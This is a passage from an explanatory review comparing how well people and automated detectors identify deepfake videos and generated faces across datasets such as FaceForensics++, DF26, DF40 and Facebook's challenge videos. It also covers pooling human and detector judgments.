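The fakes in FaceForensics++ came from four programs and the real clips from YouTube. Training pushes a detector to use any difference between the two groups, even one specific to those programs or that footage. Such a difference might be the way DeepFakes blends the edge of a face, or the blur from a network that works on 64 by 64 pixels. XceptionNet's success at identifying which method made a fake suggests that it had learned some traces of this kind.

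Such a detector can fail on other videos in two ways. A newer program may not leave the traces the detector relies on, so its fakes pass as real. Or a real video may contain similar traces because of the camera, the lighting or the compression, so the detector wrongly flags it as fake.

### How far the scores fall

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of nine recent detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, on two sets of videos. Celeb-DF++, an extended version of Celeb-DF, contains face swaps and talking faces. DF26, their own dataset, has 271 real clips of people speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, and 2,420 fakes from seven video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1. The generators produced the whole scene from a text description or a single real frame, so the fakes have no seam between a false face and a real head.

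The researchers also showed people silent clips from both sets. These are the results for people and five of the detectors, with AUC out of 100:

| | AUC, Celeb-DF++ | AUC, DF26 | Accuracy, Celeb-DF++ | Accuracy, DF26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 94.3 | 49.8 | 87.7% | 50.1% |
| PwTF-DVD | 92.3 | 63.1 | 84.3% | 59.0% |
| GenD-PE | 89.9 | 69.7 | 83.1% | 64.1% |
| DFD-HR | 81.6 | 63.5 | 73.0% | 59.3% |
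| Effort | 78.7 | 44.0 | 70.2% | 44.3% |
| People | – | – | about 75% | 64.3% |

The detectors' accuracies are calculated from their equal error rates, so they assume the cut-off at which a detector is wrong equally often on real and fake videos. Finding that cut-off requires labelled videos of the same kind, so the detectors would probably do worse in practice. The human figures are the average of two percentages: the real videos that people labelled correctly and the fake videos that they labelled correctly.

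On Celeb-DF++, the best detectors clearly outperformed people. On DF26, only GenD-PE matched them. Effort's AUC of 44 means it usually gave real clips higher fakeness scores than fake ones. Shykula and colleagues describe people as near chance on DF26 because people caught only 52.6% of the fakes. But people flagged just 24% of the real clips as fake, so they could tell real and fake clips apart to some extent.

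Newer detectors seem to work better on other face swaps. A 2021 detector trained on FaceForensics++ had an AUC of 70 on the original Celeb-DF, while the newer GenD-PE had 89.9 on the extended version. Fully generated video is a bigger change than a different set of face swaps, and videos from commercial generators were the hardest to detect. PwTF-DVD, which analyses movement as well as single frames, had an AUC of 70.5 on open-source generators and 48.3 on commercial ones.

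### Three experiments with Facebook's videos

Three groups of researchers compared people with detectors on videos from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge. The outcome depended on whether the detector had been trained on that collection.

In *Deepfake detection*, Korshunov and Marcel (2020) asked 60 people at Idiap, a Swiss research institute, to judge 60 fakes and 60 originals. Each video got about 19 answers. The researchers also trained two networks, XceptionNet and EfficientNet-B4, separately on Google's actor videos and on Celeb-DF, which gave them four detectors. All four had AUCs of 99.99 or 100 on test videos from the collections they had trained on. On Facebook's videos, people had an AUC of 87.47, higher than any detector's.

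Later papers disagree about whether people or detectors did better. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, cite a 2021 version of the study as showing that detectors did clearly better, but the curves in the 2020 paper show people ahead. The choice of videos may have helped people. Korshunov and Marcel picked the fakes by eye, in five equal groups from very easy to very difficult, so the set included many with obvious flaws. The detectors had the most trouble with fakes that people found easy. People recognised only 24.5% of the very difficult ones.

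A much larger study had a similar result. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, showed 70 ten-second clips to 1,901 students, who were right 63% of the time. The FaceForensics version of XceptionNet was right 49% of the time. It caught 83% of the fakes but also flagged 86% of the real videos, so its warnings were useless on this footage. The students caught 50% of the fakes and flagged 25% of the real videos.

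By contrast, *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) used the challenge's winning model, which had trained on other videos from the same collection. Its two online experiments had 15,016 participants. In the main one, 9,492 people judged videos from a random sample of 50, half of them fake. The model was right on 80% of the videos. Recruited participants were right 66% of the time, and visitors who found the website themselves were right 69% of the time, or 72% if they watched at least ten videos.

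So the model beat the typical person, although the researchers call the two "similarly accurate" in the paper's abstract. That description fits the crowd better. When the researchers averaged participants' answers to each video, the crowd was right on 76% to 86% of the videos, depending on which participants were included.

In the other experiment, people saw a fake beside its original and had to pick the fake. Of those who judged at least ten pairs, 82% beat the model's official accuracy of 65%. This is weak evidence that people detect fakes better than the model, because choosing between two versions is easier than judging one. The model's accuracy is also probably higher than 65%, since the model was right on 80% of a random sample from the same test set.

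The participants in these studies knew they were looking for fakes. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports that people who had not been warned were right 51% of the time. It compares this with the 66% that Groh and colleagues found, though the two studies had different participants and methods.

### Two hundred people and 95 detectors

In early 2025, a US judge asked Postiglione and colleagues to make a deepfake of him chopping wood. They swapped other people's faces into the footage, and the detectors they tried did not recognise the results as fake. The camera moved and zoomed, and the face was often small or partly out of sight, which is rare in benchmark videos.

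They then ran a larger comparison on two sets of 1,000 videos, each half real and half fake. The first was a sample from DF40, a benchmark with mostly frontal, clearly visible faces. The fakes in this sample came from ten methods. For the second, CharadesDF, 100 people filmed themselves at home on their own devices, doing things like drinking from a mug or walking around a room. The researchers made this second set's fakes with FaceFusion, a publicly available face-swapping tool.

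For each set, 100 paid participants rated 60 videos on a five-point scale from "definitely authentic" to "definitely a deepfake". The researchers also took 32 detector designs and trained each one separately on FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF and DF40's training videos. One combination was impossible, leaving 95 detectors. The average person was right 74.3% of the time on DF40 and 78.4% on the home videos, while the average detector was right 61.0% and 53.7% of the time.

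Those averages include some detectors that barely worked. At least eleven of the 95 gave all or nearly all of the DF40 videos the same label, which guarantees about 50%. Nobody would choose one of these for real use, so the best detectors matter more than the average:

| Training data | DF40, average | DF40, best | Home videos, average | Home videos, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 57.2% | 79.3% (SPSL) | 53.6% | 63.1% (UCF) |
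| Celeb-DF | 54.5% | 65.8% (Effort) | 54.1% | 61.4% (CORE) |
| DF40 | 71.3% | 93.4% (FFD) | 53.2% | 62.8% (Effort) |
| People | 74.3% | | 78.4% | |

The claim that people outperform detectors on DF40 therefore needs a qualification. Of the 32 detectors trained on DF40's own training videos, 15 beat the average person, and the best did so by 19 points. That is much like the 2019 comparison, in which XceptionNet also faced familiar kinds of fakes. (Some people were very good too. The top quarter of participants scored between 81% and 98%.)

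Of the 32 detectors trained on FaceForensics++, only SPSL beat the average person on DF40. XceptionNet scored 65.1%, compared with 95.73% on the HQ images in 2019. Yet some of the test's real videos came from FaceForensics++, and one of its ten methods, FaceSwap, was also used in FaceForensics++.

On the home videos, even the best detector was 15 points behind the average person. The test also favored the software, because the results cover only the 779 videos that passed a face-detection step. Training on DF40 gave no advantage here, although DF40 includes fakes from InSwapper and two of the five face-swapping models used to make the home videos are versions of InSwapper. This suggests that a large part of the problem was the unfamiliar footage, which was darker and less sharp and showed more faces from the side.

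A badly placed cut-off explains some of the failure. The detector Effort, trained on FaceForensics++, had the best AUC on the home videos, 75.3, but an accuracy of only 57.7%. Someone with labelled examples of similar footage could choose a better cut-off, but that would not have closed the gap with individual people, whose average AUC was 84.6.

### Opposite errors

Postiglione and colleagues found that people erred mostly by missing fakes, while detectors erred mostly by raising false alarms. They pooled each group's ratings and counted a mistake as confident if the group's probability was more than 0.7 away from the truth. People made confident mistakes on 27 videos, 22 of which were fakes that they took for real. Detectors made them on 8 other videos, all real ones that they took for fakes.

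That is only 35 videos, and the lack of overlap isn't surprising. With 8 confident human mistakes and 7 detector mistakes among 779 home videos, chance would produce fewer than 0.1 shared mistakes on average. The evidence is consistent with independent errors and doesn't show that one group tends to be right where the other is wrong.

There is better evidence that people and machines make different kinds of errors. The published accuracy and F1 (a score that combines missed fakes and false alarms) imply that the pooled detectors caught about 86% of the fake home videos but also flagged about 64% of the real ones. The pooled human ratings caught about 91% of the fakes and flagged about 6% of the real videos. XceptionNet's false alarms on the hidden FaceForensics++ benchmark and on Facebook's videos fit this pattern, as does people's tendency to answer "real" when in doubt.

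However, a detector on familiar footage can catch more fakes than people do without raising more false alarms. In the study by Groh and colleagues, the model caught 84% of the fakes and the recruited participants caught 57%, while both recognised about three quarters of the real videos as real.

### Combining people and detectors

If the two groups make different mistakes, averaging their answers should cancel some of them. Postiglione and colleagues first averaged the ratings within each group, giving more weight to the more accurate judges:

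p(group) = Σ wⱼpⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability that judge j gives to a video being fake, and wⱼ is that judge's accuracy on all the other videos. They then took the midpoint of the two groups:

p(combined) = ½ (p(people) + p(detectors))

Suppose people give a real video a 10% probability of being fake, while the detectors give it 80%. The average is 45%, so the video correctly counts as real. Averaging also makes confident mistakes rarer almost by construction, because neither group can push the result to an extreme without the other.

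| | DF40 | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Average detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People, pooled | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors, pooled | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors, pooled | 94.1% | 92.4% |

On DF40, the mixture beat both people alone and detectors alone. On the home videos, it did no better than people alone, because the detectors added little. Most of the gain there came from having several people rate each video. The 100 participants rated 60 videos each, which gave every video about six human ratings.

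The 94.1% is only slightly higher than the 93.4% that a single detector, FFD, reached alone, and the difference is within the margin of error of about 1.4 points. The weights were also set using the right answers for the other test videos, which helps to pick out the detectors that suit this material. With plain averages, the pooled detectors fell from 86.9% to 79.6%, though the mixture still scored 92.5%.

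In a test closer to everyday use, Groh and colleagues showed people the model's estimate after their first guess and let them change their answer. Accuracy among recruited participants rose from 66% to 73%, still below the model's 80%. People also followed the model's estimate when it was wrong. After they saw that the model gave a fake video of Kim Jong-un only a 2% chance of being fake, the share who judged the video correctly fell from 56% to 34%.

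Pooling also matters when interpreting other studies. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026), 271 people judged silent five-second clips, most of them made with recent programs that animate a face. The human AUC was 93.1, and the best of ten detectors, UCF, reached 72.5. But the researchers averaged about 17 ratings for each clip before calculating the human score, and the detectors were old, with designs from 2018 to 2023.

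Pooling raised the human AUC on DF40 from 82.3 to 95.2 in the data from Postiglione and colleagues. If pooling helped as much here, a single person would still have beaten UCF, but by about 8 points instead of 21.

### Where detectors keep their lead

Machines' advantage over people is clearest on still images of invented faces. In another experiment by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, 2,203 students each rated 200 faces, half of them photographs and half made by StyleGAN2, a program that generates portraits of people who don't exist. The students were right 49% of the time, and a detector designed for generated images was right 97%. The researchers had removed fakes with visible flaws, which made the task harder for people. But *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), which reviews nine studies of fake faces, also reports that untrained people often scored close to chance on high-quality ones.

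Results on video are more mixed. *Unmasking Illusions* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2024) found that all five of its detectors beat people on the same 40 audiovisual clips. *Humans Versus Machines* (Goh, Pan and Lee) found that people did better than machines in its own short study.

The accuracy figures for individual people and single detectors line up fairly well with how familiar the test was to the detector:

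| Test | Detector's training | People | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ stills, HQ | Same four methods | 66.6% | 95.7% |
| Generated portraits (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | Generated images | 49% | 97% |
| DF40 videos (Postiglione and colleagues) | DF40, best of 32 | 74.3% | 93.4% |
| Facebook's videos (Groh and colleagues) | Same collection | 66–72% | 80% |
| DF40 videos (Postiglione and colleagues) | FaceForensics++, best of 32 | 74.3% | 79.3% |
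| Fully generated videos (Shykula and colleagues) | FaceForensics++, best of 9 | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Facebook's videos (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | FaceForensics++ | 63% | 49% |
| Home videos (Postiglione and colleagues) | FaceForensics++, best of 32 | 78.4% | 63.1% |

We can't tell from the table how much motion matters, because the studies that used stills also used different fakes and different detectors. The effect of familiarity is easier to isolate, because the two DF40 rows have the same people and the same videos. Changing the training data raised the best detector's lead from 5 points to 19.

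People don't always beat machines on unfamiliar videos either. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) reports a November test of AI-manipulated video in which 225 people labelled 22 clips. They caught 44.5% of the fakes and recognised 66.9% of the real clips, an average of 55.7%. The best conventional detector, D3, averaged 65.0%, though apparently on a much larger set of clips.

D3 would still be of little use for screening a social network, where nearly all videos are real. With its cut-off set to flag only 1% of real clips, it caught 1.3% of the fakes, hardly more than it would by flagging clips at random. The best detector at that setting, WaveRep, caught 14.1%.
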